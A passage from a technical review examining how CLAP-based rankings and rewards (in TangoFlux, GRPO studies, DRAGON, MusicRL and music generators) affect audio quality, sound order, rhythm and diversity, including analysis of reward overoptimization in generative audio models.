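A bigger problem is that the relevance scale gave little weight to the order of sounds. On two-sound prompts, Liao and colleagues defined 5 as both sounds "generated well" and lower scores by how many were missing, so a stacked clip could get full marks. On three-sound prompts, a clip with all three sounds in the wrong order still got 4, and a clip with one sound missing got 3. If every BATON clip contained all three sounds, the average rating of 4.41 would require the right order in only 41% of the clips. BATON's 0.58-point gain over Tango on that scale could come entirely from including sounds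 that Tango left out, even if BATON played many of them at the wrong time.

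## What happens when CLAP ranks or rewards the generator repeatedly?

Tango 2 and BATON were trained on fixed sets of clips made by the original Tango. TangoFlux generates new clips and ranks them with CLAP in each round of training, while GRPO scores new clips throughout training. TangoFlux and GRPO therefore give the generator more chances to learn what raises the score. A small bias in the ranking can also build up, because each round starts from a generator already shaped by earlier rankings.

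### TangoFlux's five rounds

Hung and colleagues first trained their generator on about 400,000 clips from WavCaps, a large captioned collection, and then on the 45,000 clips of the AudioCaps training set. They call the result TangoFlux-base. They then ran a loop called CLAP-Ranked Preference Optimization (CRPO) five times:

1. They drew 20,000 prompts at random from the AudioCaps training captions.
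2. The current generator made five clips for each prompt.
3. CLAP scored the clips. The highest-scoring clip became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser.
4. The generator trained on the 20,000 pairs for eight epochs, and the result became the starting point for the next round.

Unlike Tango 2's rule, this one sets no minimum score or score difference within a pair. Many of the differences were probably small. In the best-of-N test, choosing the best of five clips raised the finished model's CLAP score by only 0.014. If the worst of five is equally far below the average, a winner and loser from that model would differ by about 0.03 on the evaluation checkpoint, compared with 0.193 in Audio-alpaca. The gap was probably wider on the checkpoint used for ranking, and TangoFlux-base may have made more varied clips. Still, DPO does not reduce a pair's weight when its scores are close.

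Repeated ranking can change a generator much more than a single selection can. Suppose each round made the generator's ordinary output match the best of five clips from the previous round. The second round would then select from clips that were already the best of five, so its output would match the best of 25 original clips. After five rounds, the output would match the best of 3,125, and the divergence bound would be about 7.05 nats, compared with 0.81 for one selection.

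A rare fault could spread quickly. Suppose 1% of clips had stacked sounds, CLAP always ranked them highest, and each new model reproduced the best of five clips from the last. The share of clips with stacked sounds would grow to 4.9% after one round, 22% after two, 72% after three and over 99% after four. DPO doesn't reproduce best-of-five selection exactly, and CLAP is unlikely to favour one fault so consistently, so these numbers are illustrative, not an estimate for TangoFlux. But the loop has little to stop such a drift, because the frozen copy that DPO uses for comparison is replaced by a newer one each round, and the loss therefore doesn't tie the fifth version to TangoFlux-base.

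### A loss that falls while both errors rise

DPO's loss can fall a long way even when the generator's prediction error rises on both the winning and losing clips. Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 1.00 on both clips, and β is 10. At the start, the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If training raises the error to 1.05 on the winner and 1.20 on the loser, the loss falls by more than two thirds, to −log σ(1.5), or 0.20.

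Hung and colleagues therefore added the ordinary flow-matching error on the winning clip:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CRPO}=\mathcal{L}_{DPO}+\mathbb{E}\,\ell_\theta(x^w)$$

In the example, this total falls from 1.69 to 1.25. A generator that kept the winner's error at 1.00 and raised the loser's to 1.15 would have the same DPO loss but a total of 1.20. The new term makes the second generator score slightly better, but the first still scores much better than the starting point.

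The measured errors behaved much like this. Hung and colleagues trained with each loss on a fixed set of pairs from TangoFlux-base and recorded the average errors on the winners and losers after every round. Both errors rose with both losses, but the rise accelerated after the third round with DPO alone and stayed slower and steadier with the added term. Two clips for the same prompt are often similar, so a change that makes the generator worse at predicting the loser probably makes it worse at predicting the winner too.

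The added term was meant to keep the generator close to good audio. Hung and colleagues found that it raised the CLAP score, which training was already optimizing. FD and label divergence, which should detect drift away from real audio, stayed about the same.

The choice of clips may explain this. The CRPO anchor term trains the generator to imitate the winners, which are its own clips selected by CLAP, whereas BATON's restraint used original training recordings. If CLAP selects clips with stacked or exaggerated sounds, the anchor reinforces those faults.

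Kuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of imitation in *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following via Fine-Grained Feedback*. When they trained TangoFlux-base only on winning clips, with the ordinary loss, its FD worsened from 19.92 to 26.45. DPO on winners and losers left it at 20.07. An audio language model had selected these winners, and the learning rate was ten times that of CRPO, so the effect in TangoFlux could be much smaller.

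### New pairs and reused pairs

Hung and colleagues also ran five rounds on the same set of pairs to test whether the loop needs new clips. The CLAP score peaked in the second round and then fell, while label divergence rose. By the fifth round, both were worse than after the first. With new clips in every round, the CLAP score rose until the fourth round and label divergence fell throughout. Hung and colleagues stopped after five rounds because the gains had levelled off.

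Hung and colleagues suggest that reward overoptimization could explain the decline with reused pairs. If so, the generator overoptimized a reward other than CLAP, because exploiting CLAP should have raised the CLAP score. The margin between winners and losers, which DPO rewards directly, kept growing. The generator seems to have overfitted to a set of old clips. The score from the ranking checkpoint could also have kept rising while the score from the evaluation checkpoint fell, but they published only the evaluation score.

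The same decline occurred without CLAP. When Kuan, Kim and colleagues reused pairs that an audio language model had judged, the share of clips with the right sounds in the right order fell after the second round, and FAD rose sharply. With new pairs, results kept improving and levelled off after three or four rounds. The similar timing suggests that outdated pairs caused the decline in both studies. But the decline may not be inevitable. Hung and colleagues also used fixed pairs in their experiment with the two losses, and they describe the benchmark results as improving despite the rising errors.

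### What five rounds did to the audio

By Hung and colleagues' automatic metrics, CRPO improved everything. The first number in each cell is for TangoFlux-base.

| Measure | All AudioCaps prompts | Prompts with several events |
|---|---|---|
| FD (OpenL3 features) | 80.2 → 75.1 | 79.7 → 75.2 |
| Label divergence | 1.22 → 1.15 | 1.23 → 1.20 |
| Inception score | 11.7 → 12.2 | 10.7 → 11.1 |
| CLAP score | 0.431 → 0.480 | 0.438 → 0.488 |

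The CLAP score rose by 0.049, more than twice the gain from choosing the best of 15 clips from the finished model. FD still improved, whereas FAD had worsened in Tango 2 and BATON. On prompts with several events, for which CLAP's preference labels are least reliable, the CLAP score rose as much as it did across all prompts, but label divergence improved less than half as much.

Most of the improvement in FD came after the first round of CRPO, with the four later rounds lowering it by another 4 points. If repeated ranking by CLAP had been pushing the audio away from real recordings, FD should have started to rise. One round of CRPO gave an FD of 79.1 and a CLAP score of 0.453, compared with 80.0 and 0.448 for one round on Audio-alpaca and 80.5 and 0.437 for one on BATON's data. These differences are small, and CRPO had an advantage because its clips came from TangoFlux-base itself.

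Kuan, Kim and colleagues tested both versions again with other tools. CRPO had lowered FAD from 3.37 to 2.34, but they measured nearly the same FD for both versions, 19.92 and 20.23, and the same label divergence, 1.16. They also used an audio language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, to check which sounds were present and in what order. For prompts with three sounds in sequence, the share of clips containing all three rose from 48.3% to 61.4%. Among those clips, the share in the right order fell from 67.9% to 65.2%.

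That is roughly the result to expect from CLAP, whose score can reveal a missing sound but barely changes with the order of the sounds. The small decline isn't good evidence of harm, because the tuned model included every sound for more prompts, some of them probably harder, and order improved slightly for prompts with two or four sounds.

Listeners in Hung and colleagues' own test ranked TangoFlux first among four generators for both quality and relevance. But the test left out TangoFlux-base, and the other three generators differ from TangoFlux in design and training data, so the test can't show whether the five rounds of CLAP ranking made the audio sound better or worse.

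### CLAP as the only online reward

GRPO trains the generator on the score itself rather than on preference pairs, so any exploitation should be easier to see. In *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Tsinghua University fine-tuned TangoFlux on an internal dataset for which a language model had written more detailed captions. They then applied GRPO with different rewards.

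| Reward | FD (lower is better) | Label divergence (lower is better) | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161.93 ± 5.52 | 1.0279 ± 0.0110 | 0.5456 ± 0.0342 |
| CLAP | 171.78 ± 5.45 | 1.0600 ± 0.0144 | 0.5652 ± 0.0329 |
| FAD | 157.72 ± 5.31 | 1.0900 ± 0.0176 | 0.5531 ± 0.0271 |
| Label divergence | 167.45 ± 6.42 | 1.0210 ± 0.0183 | 0.5588 ± 0.0297 |
| All three | 158.76 ± 5.74 | 1.0117 ± 0.0192 | 0.5673 ± 0.0299 |

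With CLAP as the only reward, the CLAP score rose while FD and label divergence got worse, as one would expect from reward overoptimization. The ranges for FD overlap slightly, so that change could be noise, but the ranges for label divergence don't, so that change is stronger evidence of harm. The gain in CLAP score is the least certain of the three changes because it is much smaller than its margins. Gu and colleagues don't say whether the margins are standard deviations, standard errors or confidence intervals.

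The other single rewards had side effects too. Rewarding FAD raised label divergence more than rewarding CLAP did, and rewarding label divergence raised FD, though within the margins. So the problem may be that training on any narrow reward, including CLAP, neglects what the reward doesn't measure.

The combined reward gave the highest CLAP score and the lowest label divergence, and its FD was close to the best. Training on CLAP alone thus made the other measures worse without achieving a higher CLAP score. However, the combined reward would be hard to reproduce, because Gu and colleagues call it weighted but write it as an unweighted sum, and they don't explain how they assign a single clip a reward for FAD, which is calculated over a whole set of clips.

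Reinforcement learning had a much smaller effect than the fine-tuning before it, which lowered FD from 181.49 to 161.93 and raised the CLAP score from 0.3259 to 0.5456. There was no listening test. The combined reward used the same three kinds of measure as the evaluation, which partly explains its good results.

Li and colleagues got a better result from CLAP in *Resonate*. Their generator had been trained on about 3.7 million captioned clips, without preference tuning. They ran GRPO for 1,000 steps on AudioCaps prompts, then tested the model on 1,500 prompts from TTA-Bench, a benchmark with many scenes that combine several sounds.

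| Reward | CU | PQ | CLAP score | AQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.238 | 5.923 | 0.458 | 0.651 |
| CLAP | 5.276 | 6.063 | 0.479 | 0.711 |
| Audio language model | 5.328 | 6.064 | 0.476 | 0.737 |

Here the CLAP reward improved every measure, including three that were not used in that training. Its AQAScore gain was about 70% of the gain from using an audio language model as the reward, even though the evaluation model belongs to the same family as that reward model.

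The increase in PQ is surprising, since selecting clips by CLAP had barely changed PQ in *SCORE*. The two rewards produced almost exactly the same increase, so the cause may be their shared training procedure. GRPO adds noise during generation. Either reward model would probably give lower scores to clips with leftover noise, so the generator could learn to remove it. Training with a random reward would test this conjecture, because if PQ still rose, the reward could not be the cause.

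The gains also depended on the online method. When Li and colleagues used DPO instead of GRPO, PQ hardly changed (5.924) and AQAScore reached only 0.676. They did not ask listeners to rate the CLAP-trained version.

### Why the two studies might disagree

The two results may not contradict each other, because the CLAP score is the only kind of measure the studies share. Gu and colleagues compared their clips with reference recordings, while Li and colleagues used measures that need no reference. If CLAP training makes audio cleaner than the recordings in the test set, FD can get worse while PQ improves. Cleaner audio explains the rise in label divergence less well, because that measure depends on which sounds a tagger detects. It could rise because clips contain extra or exaggerated sounds, or because a correct clip differs from its reference.

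The strength of the training may also have differed. Li and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 and groups of 24 clips. Gu and colleagues don't report their penalty weight, group size or number of steps. Their learning rate started at 0.0001, ten times the maximum in TangoFlux's preference training, so their generator may have changed more during training. The similar gains in CLAP score, about 0.02 in each study, don't show whether it did, because a generator can change in many ways that the score doesn't measure.

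Another possible cause is the starting model. If Gu and colleagues began with the finished TangoFlux rather than TangoFlux-base, CLAP had already ranked its clips for five rounds. Those rounds might have made the easy improvements, such as adding missing sounds, and left mainly changes that exploit the score. Li and colleagues' generator still had the easy improvements to make. Testing these explanations would require training one starting model for several lengths of time and measuring both FD and PQ at each length, preferably alongside listener ratings.

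### CLAP as a guardrail

In a combined reward, the other terms can also outweigh CLAP similarity. In *AV-GRPO*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained LTX-2.3, a 22-billion-parameter model that generates video with sound. They rewarded the audio for predicted aesthetic quality, CLAP similarity and synchronisation with the picture, after putting all three on a common scale. Audio that doesn't match the prompt could still score well on aesthetic quality and synchronisation.

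They solved this by setting a threshold for the average CLAP score of a group of clips. When the average falls below it, they drop the other two rewards, so better quality and timing can't make up for a poor match with the prompt. After training, predicted audio quality on their main benchmark rose from 5.097 to 5.798 and the CLAP score from 0.408 to 0.468. The match between text and audio, measured by ImageBind, a separate model not used in the reward, rose from 0.143 to 0.185.

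The ImageBind result makes it less likely that the generator merely exploited a quirk of CLAP, although ImageBind also compares vectors and may share some of CLAP's weaknesses. As in Gu and colleagues' study, CLAP did well alongside other rewards. But Xu and colleagues changed several parts of the training method at once, so the results don't show how much the threshold contributed.

### Replacing CLAP with an audio language model

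Kuan, Kim and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between CLAP and an audio language model. They trained TangoFlux-base with one round of DPO and varied only how they chose the preference pairs. One version paired the clips with the highest and lowest CLAP scores. For the other, they used Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to check each clip for every requested sound and then identify the order of the sounds. A winner had to contain all the sounds in the right order, while a loser was missing a sound or had the wrong order.

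Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a larger model from the same family, did the automatic evaluation. The "sound stories" in the table are short narrative prompts with two to four sounds. The order figures cover only clips that contain every sound in the prompt.

| Measure | TangoFlux-base | Pairs from CLAP | Pairs from the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners: relevance (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.55 | 4.28 |
| Listeners: quality (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.32 | 3.39 |
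| Three sounds: all present | 48.3% | 54.4% | 69.1% |
| Three sounds: right order | 67.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
| Sound stories: all present | 43.7% | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| Sound stories: right order | 82.3% | 81.2% | 85.1% |
| AudioCaps: FD | 19.92 | 20.52 | 20.07 |
| AudioCaps: CLAP score | 0.365 | 0.379 | 0.375 |

CLAP's pairs helped the generator include more sounds but barely improved their order, while the language model's pairs improved both. Listeners heard a large difference in relevance between the two versions, even though their CLAP scores were nearly the same.

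Three people rated 50 clips, so there were at most 150 ratings per version. If single ratings vary by about one point, the difference between two versions has a standard error of at least 0.12. The language model's gain of 0.89 in relevance is therefore convincing, but CLAP's gain of 0.16 in relevance and loss of 0.06 in quality could be due to chance. One round of CLAP ranking brought little benefit and no harm that these listeners could detect.

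Part of the advantage may come from the selection rule instead of the model. The clips with the highest and lowest CLAP scores can always be paired, even if all the clips for a prompt are equally good or bad. The language model's rule produces a pair only if one clip passes every check and another fails at least one. A fairer test would discard CLAP pairs with small score differences, as Tango 2 did.

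How the language model gives feedback also matters. Kuan, Kim and colleagues tried a version in which the language model only wrote a caption for each clip, and a text model compared that caption with the prompt. For prompts with three sounds, 37.9% of the resulting generator's clips had every sound in the right order. This was about the same as with CLAP's pairs (37.3%) and far below the 55.0% with separate checks. A one-sentence caption can leave out a quiet sound or make the order unclear.

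*StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) nevertheless bases its GRPO reward on a caption that an audio understanding model writes for each clip. To make the reward less noisy, the developers removed instructions that were ambiguous or hard to verify. *CoTTAGE* (2026) instead trains a judge on listeners' ratings, with separate scores for relevance and sound quality. The judge writes a justification before it gives a score. Gemini wrote the justifications for the first training stage after seeing the listeners' scores, so they may be plausible without being the real reasons for the ratings.

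### Can a generator exploit an audio language model too?

Li and colleagues mention reward hacking in one of their experiments, and the reward in question was the audio language model, not CLAP. They varied a setting, a, that controls how much noise GRPO adds while a clip is forming:

$$\sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

AQAScore peaked at 0.737 when a was 0.7 and fell to 0.732 when a was 0.9. Li and colleagues write that too much noise can "easily lead to reward hacking", but they describe no examples. A simpler possible explanation for the small drop is that the generator learned less well. The added noise is three times as strong at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.5, and Xu and colleagues had to cap it because it could overwhelm the signal and destabilise training.

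The way the reward works gives better reasons to expect exploitation. *Resonate* asks its reward model only whether the sounds are present, so a clip that plays them all at once can earn the full reward. GRPO also magnifies small differences in the reward, such as between probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, so even when the model already recognises every sound, the generator can still gain by making the sounds easier to recognise, perhaps louder or longer.

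Production complexity rose from 3.002 to 3.232 when Li and colleagues trained with this reward. The clips may have become more crowded, or they may have included sounds the original generator left out. Listeners seemed to like the result, and their average rating rose from 3.44 to 3.86 for quality and from 3.37 to 3.83 for relevance. The test used only ten clips, so these gains are uncertain, but they show no sign that the generator had overoptimized the reward after 1,000 steps.

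The separate checks that Kuan, Kim and colleagues used should be harder to exploit by stacking sounds, because a clip that plays everything at once should fail the order check. But their judge, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, makes many mistakes on complex clips. In a test with sequences of real sounds, it got both presence and order completely right for 85.3% of clips with two sounds, 66.2% with three and 43.2% with four. Random mistakes would mainly slow training. But if the judge misses quiet or brief sounds more often, its mistakes would favour clips with prominent sounds.

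People and the language model agreed on 89.8% of judgments about whether a sound was present in generated clips, and on 93.5% of judgments about order. Those clips came from existing generators, and agreement could fall once a generator has trained on the language model's answers for many rounds, as it could with CLAP tuned on human ratings. Measuring agreement again after each round would show whether it falls.

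## Do music generators trained on CLAP show the same failures?

Sound-effect prompts usually name events, so a generator's mistakes are often clear. Music prompts mostly name a genre, a mood and some instruments, and very different pieces can fit them. Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) point out in *MusicRL* that "upbeat workout music" could mean a retro guitar solo or a technopop beat. They divide what listeners want into adherence to the text, acoustic quality and musicality, and say that musicality is the hardest to measure automatically.

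The possible failures also differ in music. Instruments normally play together, so simultaneous sounds aren't necessarily a fault. The musical counterpart of event stacking would be a crowded arrangement in which every instrument in the prompt plays all the time. Exaggeration would make a piece a caricature of its genre, and a generator that always used the same high-scoring formula would produce pieces that sound alike.

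### What a short-clip score can register in music

The models that compare music with text usually take ten seconds of audio, while the generators in *MusicRL* and *DRAGON*, a 2025 study from Berkeley and Adobe, make clips of 30 and 32 seconds. Both studies therefore cut each clip into K segments and average the scores:

$$R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(f_a(x_k),\,f_t(c)\big)$$

Here x_k is a segment and c is the prompt. If the segments don't overlap, reordering them leaves R unchanged, so the reward can't measure whether a melody returns or the piece builds to a climax.

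The average also compares every segment with the whole prompt, so it could reward a crowded arrangement over one that follows the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "solo piano, then full orchestra". A faithful piece might score 0.30 for the piano, 0.45 for the transition and 0.35 for the orchestra, an average of 0.37. A piece with piano and orchestra throughout could score 0.45 in every segment. These scores are invented, and no one has tested the example on a real model.

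LAION-CLAP has a checkpoint for music, and all three CLAP studies below use it. Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose it for *MR-FLOWDPO* so that the reward would reflect musical elements such as genre. The music checkpoint may recognise bossa nova more reliably than a general checkpoint, but Cheng and Lerch's results with altered captions suggest that it still has CLAP's basic weakness.

### MusicRL and the MuLan reward

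Google DeepMind's MusicRL came before the CLAP studies. Cideron and colleagues trained MusicLM, which generates audio one token at a time, using online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The reward came from MuLan, a contrastive model of music and text. They compared it with a predictor of acoustic quality and a reward model trained on users' choices.

| Reward | MuLan score | Predicted quality (1 to 5) |
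|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| MuLan | 0.71 | 4.1 |
| Quality | 0.61 | 4.6 |
| MuLan and quality | 0.71 | 4.4 |
| User preferences | 0.55 | 4.0 |

Training on MuLan alone raised predicted quality by 0.6 points, so the similarity reward did not make the audio worse by this measure. Listeners did not rate that version, but they preferred the version trained on both MuLan and quality to MusicLM in 83% of the comparisons that were not ties.

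Cideron and colleagues report overoptimization for the other two rewards. After 10,000 steps of training on quality alone, the user-preference model began to give the music lower scores. Training on user preferences reached that point in fewer than 2,000 steps, and training too long could sharply reduce the MuLan score. They report no such decline from training on the MuLan reward. However, they chose which version of each model to test partly by listening, which would tend to exclude obviously damaged versions.

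In their user data, text similarity was only weakly related to what people liked. Users of a public demo heard two clips for the same prompt and could mark a favourite, which produced 300,000 comparisons. In the 15,000 held out for evaluation, the clip with the higher MuLan score was the favourite only 51.6% of the time. That is about four standard errors above chance, so the link is probably real, but it is too weak to be very useful. The clip with higher predicted quality was the favourite 53.3% of the time.

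The reward model trained on users' choices reached 60% accuracy, as did members of the research team when they judged a small sample. When the model received only three to five seconds of each clip, its accuracy fell to 56%, so part of what users liked apparently takes longer to hear. Removing the prompt made little difference. Users weren't told to judge how well the clips matched the prompt, and both clips came from the same generator, so the two clips in many pairs may have matched it about equally well. Even so, *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a survey, cites the result as evidence that current metrics are inadequate for music.

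### Training on the CLAP score alone

Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGON*, tested 20 rewards on one diffusion generator of instrumental music, including the CLAP score by itself. Each training step works as follows:

1. The generator makes two clips for each of 40 prompts. One time in ten, the original generator makes them instead, which helps to hold the tuned one in place.
2. The reward scores the clips. The better clip of each pair goes into a positive set and the other into a negative set.
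3. A loss moves the generator towards the positive set and away from the negative one. Most of the experiments use Diffusion-KTO, a relative of DPO that can also learn from unpaired clips.

Unlike TangoFlux's method, DRAGON keeps comparing the tuned generator with the original one throughout training. Bai and colleagues also adjust every excerpt to the same peak level before scoring it, so the generator can't earn a higher reward just by changing the volume.

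DRAGON can also optimise rewards that apply only to a whole set of clips, such as a Fréchet distance. It starts with two batches and takes the one with the better reward as the positive set. It then swaps clips between the sets one pair at a time and keeps each swap that improves the positive set's reward.

The table compares the CLAP score with four of the other rewards. "Captions" and "real music" refer to Adobe's licensed music collection, which is also the reference for both Fréchet distances. The distance for a single song is calculated by treating its short excerpts as a small distribution.

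| Reward | CLAP score | Predicted aesthetics | FAD (CLAP features) | FAD (autoencoder features) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.187 | 0.107 | 7.47 | 12.23 |
| CLAP score | 0.317 | 0.415 | 0.125 | 6.22 | 9.51 |
| Predicted aesthetics | 0.304 | 0.619 | 0.129 | 8.40 | 10.78 |
| Each song's distance to real music (autoencoder) | 0.303 | 0.562 | 0.135 | 6.76 | 7.06 |
| Each song's distance to captions (CLAP) | 0.325 | 0.541 | 0.124 | 6.24 | 9.27 |
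| A batch's distance to captions (CLAP) | 0.313 | 0.399 | 0.134 | 6.14 | 12.48 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that optimising the CLAP score improves overall quality, and much of their evidence supports this. The CLAP-trained generator scored higher than the original on predicted aesthetics for 68.7% of 2,185 prompts, with an average gain about half that of training directly on aesthetics. FAD computed with the autoencoder's features, which do not depend on CLAP, improved by 17%. One would expect the opposite if the reward had simply degraded the sound.

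The aesthetics predictor is a less independent check. It was trained on people's ratings of 1,676 pieces and doesn't use the prompt, but its input comes from CLAP's audio encoder, so a change that exploits a quirk of that encoder could raise both scores. The CLAP score correlated only weakly with the same ratings, at 0.194 overall and a rank correlation of 0.135 among clips for the same prompt. The aesthetics predictor reached 0.576 and 0.484 on ratings held out from its training.

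FAD with CLAP features worsened from 0.107 to 0.125. It rose more, from 0.155 to 0.213, when the reference was Song Describer, a public collection of captioned music. Bai and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of 40 prompts, and the CLAP-trained generator was closer than the original to Song Describer in only 0.2% of them. The autoencoder mainly represents how the music sounds, while CLAP's features contain more information about what kind of music it is. The generator may therefore have come closer to the sound of real recordings while covering their range of styles less well. The other four rewards in the table also raised FAD with CLAP features, so this side effect is not specific to the CLAP score.

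Rewarding each song based on its distance to the captions raised the CLAP score more than rewarding the CLAP score itself did, and it also did better on aesthetics. Gu and colleagues likewise found in their sound-effect experiments that training on the CLAP score alone was not the best way to raise it.

### Less varied music

The last column of the table gives the Vendi score, which measures how varied a set of clips is. It uses the similarities between all the clips' CLAP vectors:

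$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The λ values are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, scaled to add up to 1. If a hundred clips fell into two groups, identical within each group and unrelated between them, the diversity score would be 2. Training on the CLAP score lowered the diversity score by 22%, from 12.23 to 9.51. This is direct evidence that the generator's output became more uniform.

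Part of the drop in diversity could be an artefact, because the reward pulls the audio vectors towards text vectors. The text vectors lie in a somewhat separate region of the space, so this pull alone could make the audio vectors more alike. But it is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Another of DRAGON's rewards, which measures a batch's distance to captions written by a language model, brought the clips slightly closer to Adobe's captions than the CLAP score did, and diversity fell only to 11.67.

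Using CLAP as a reward also doesn't have to make the outputs more alike. When the reward was the batch's distance to Adobe's captions, the generator improved almost as much on CLAP and aesthetics as with the CLAP score, and its diversity rose slightly to 12.48. This is probably because the distance reward depends on the spread of the whole batch. The CLAP score is calculated separately for each clip, so it doesn't discourage the generator from using the same successful formula for many prompts.

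However, high diversity does not guarantee good music. When Bai and colleagues rewarded diversity alone, the Vendi diversity score reached 17.23, but the predicted aesthetics score fell to −0.328 and the music became distorted.

The listening test did not include the CLAP-trained generator. Twenty-one people compared the original with two other versions, and preferred the one trained on aesthetics in 60.2% of comparisons and the one trained on each song's distance to real music in 61.0%. The latter had the lowest diversity in the table (7.06), but a listener who hears one clip from each generator can't notice that one of them keeps producing similar music. The test also used five-second excerpts, which are too short to judge the structure of a piece.

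### Rhythm under a text-only reward

Ziv and colleagues tested a CLAP-only reward as part of building a generator with three rewards. The first reward is the CLAP score and the second is the Audiobox prediction of production quality. The third is meant to capture whether the music is coherent. It uses HuBERT, a speech model that they retrained on music, which assigns each moment t of a clip X to one of 1,024 learned sound categories c:

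$$\bar p=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_c\,\log p(c\,|\,X,t)$$

This reward is high when each moment clearly fits a category. But silence and noise can also score very high, so Ziv and colleagues had to set an upper limit.

To make preference pairs, they generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts. The winner had to beat the loser on all three rewards, with a gap in the top 5% of all gaps on one reward and above the median on the other two. Unlike TangoFlux's rule, this one excludes pairs in which the clip with the higher CLAP score sounds worse or less coherent by the other measures. The final set had 90,000 pairs, and each reward had the top-5% gap in a third of them.

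An ablation added the rewards one at a time. The rhythm measure is the standard deviation of tempo estimates from successive 3.33-second windows, so lower values mean a steadier beat.

| Rewards | Production quality | Enjoyment | CLAP score | Tempo variation | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58 | 6.90 | 0.33 | 7.77 | 0.78 |
| CLAP | 7.80 | 7.21 | 0.38 | 8.40 | 1.04 |
| CLAP and production quality | 8.33 | 7.47 | 0.35 | 8.06 | 1.99 |
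| All three | 8.26 | 7.55 | 0.37 | 6.00 | 1.76 |

When CLAP was the only reward, predicted quality and enjoyment rose, but the beat became less steady and FAD got worse. Ziv and colleagues conclude that using the CLAP reward alone hurts rhythmic stability. This fits how CLAP scores music, since a clip can be recognisable as funk even if its tempo wavers.

The problem may not be specific to CLAP, though. When predicted enjoyment replaced the coherence reward, tempo variation was 8.19, also worse than before training. Every version without the coherence reward had a less steady beat than the original, so training on any set of rewards that neglects rhythm may be enough to damage it. The measure is also crude, because a 3.33-second window contains only about seven beats at a moderate tempo, and a deliberate change of tempo counts as instability.

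The rise in FAD is weaker evidence of harm. Listeners compared the full version with the original on 100 prompts from MusicCaps, a public benchmark, and gave five judgments per pair. The full version's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points overall, 20 for musicality and 24 for the match with the text. On the whole benchmark, however, FAD rose from 2.70 to 6.47, and the CLAP score fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.28, even though listeners had judged the match with the text to be better.

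Cleaner audio may explain the higher FAD here too, since many MusicCaps prompts describe live or amateur recordings. Ziv and colleagues used no preference pairs to train another generator, which could be prompted for high reward values. Its production quality was 8.25 and its FAD was 8.73, higher than after preference training. They did not ask listeners about the version trained only on CLAP, so we don't know whether people would notice its less steady beat or prefer that version anyway.

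TangoFlux's extra loss on the winning clip did not help in this case. The CLAP score was 0.37 with it and 0.38 without it.

### A small generator with several stages

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, used CLAP to train a 120-million-parameter model for a competition. Their main reward was TuneJury, a model that predicts which of two clips people would prefer. They first trained a new generator with each training clip's TuneJury score as an extra input. Next, in a step called expert iteration, they generated about 630 clips, ranked them by giving TuneJury and CLAP equal weight, and added the best 64 to the training data. They then changed how the score enters the network and finished with a short round of TangoFlux's CLAP-ranked training on 2,000 pairs.

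| Stage | FAD (CLAP features) | CLAP score | TuneJury score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5998 | 0.230 | −0.392 |
| New generator with score input | 0.4681 | 0.262 | 0.028 |
| Expert iteration | 0.4319 | 0.290 | 0.524 |
| Changed score input | 0.4272 | 0.283 | 0.535 |
| CLAP-ranked pairs (first submission) | 0.4238 | 0.285 | 0.533 |
| Second submission | 0.4370 | 0.300 | 0.550 |

Both submissions use the same trained generator and differ only in the random seed that starts each clip. The second has a higher CLAP score but a worse FAD than the first, as one would expect from exploiting CLAP, but here the difference comes from the seed. On 100 prompts, chance can therefore change the CLAP score by at least 0.015 and FAD by at least 0.013. Two seeds give only a rough idea of this variation, and they don't show how much retraining the generator would change the results.

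By that standard, the round of CLAP-ranked training had no detectable effect. It changed the CLAP score by 0.002 and FAD by 0.003, and Kim and colleagues describe the gain as noise. The improvement over the baseline is much larger than the gap between seeds, but most of it came before the CLAP-ranked round. All three measures in the table depend on CLAP, including TuneJury, which takes CLAP vectors as part of its input. There was no listening test.

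In an early version, Kim and colleagues' generator inserted voice-like artefacts that nobody had asked for. They had trained it on instrumental tracks made by removing the singing with software, but had calculated the TuneJury scores on the original mixes. FAD was 0.515, compared with 0.337 when the scores came from the instrumental tracks. They explain that the scores partly reflected whether a song had vocals. Plausibly, the software left traces of singing in the tracks, and the generator learned to associate them with high scores.

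The faulty reward was a preference model, not the CLAP score. But the toy model of CLAP did not predict this kind of error, in which a reward favours an unrequested sound because that sound happened to accompany high scores. Even the final system sometimes produced voice-like sounds, and Kim and colleagues ran its output through the removal software three times.

### Caricature and crowding

None of these four studies measured whether genres became caricatures or arrangements became crowded. Ziv and colleagues report only quality and enjoyment scores from the Audiobox model, but it also predicts production complexity, so they could have looked for signs of crowding with little extra work.

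In a breakdown of listeners' preferences by genre, the version with all three rewards averaged higher than the original in all 18 categories, and in eight of them the difference was larger than the margin of error. This is good evidence that the training didn't help a few genres at the expense of the rest. It doesn't rule out caricature, because a listener comparing two clips for a funk prompt may well choose the one with the more stereotypical bass line.

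DRAGON's diversity score can't settle the question either, because it covers one clip for each of 2,185 prompts. A lower score could mean that funk and jazz have become more alike, or that every funk clip now follows the same formula. Generating many clips for each prompt, before and after training on CLAP, would show which had happened. If clips within a genre became more alike while the genres stayed equally far apart, that would point to caricature.

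## Do CLAP-trained generators stack sounds and exaggerate the ones the prompt names?

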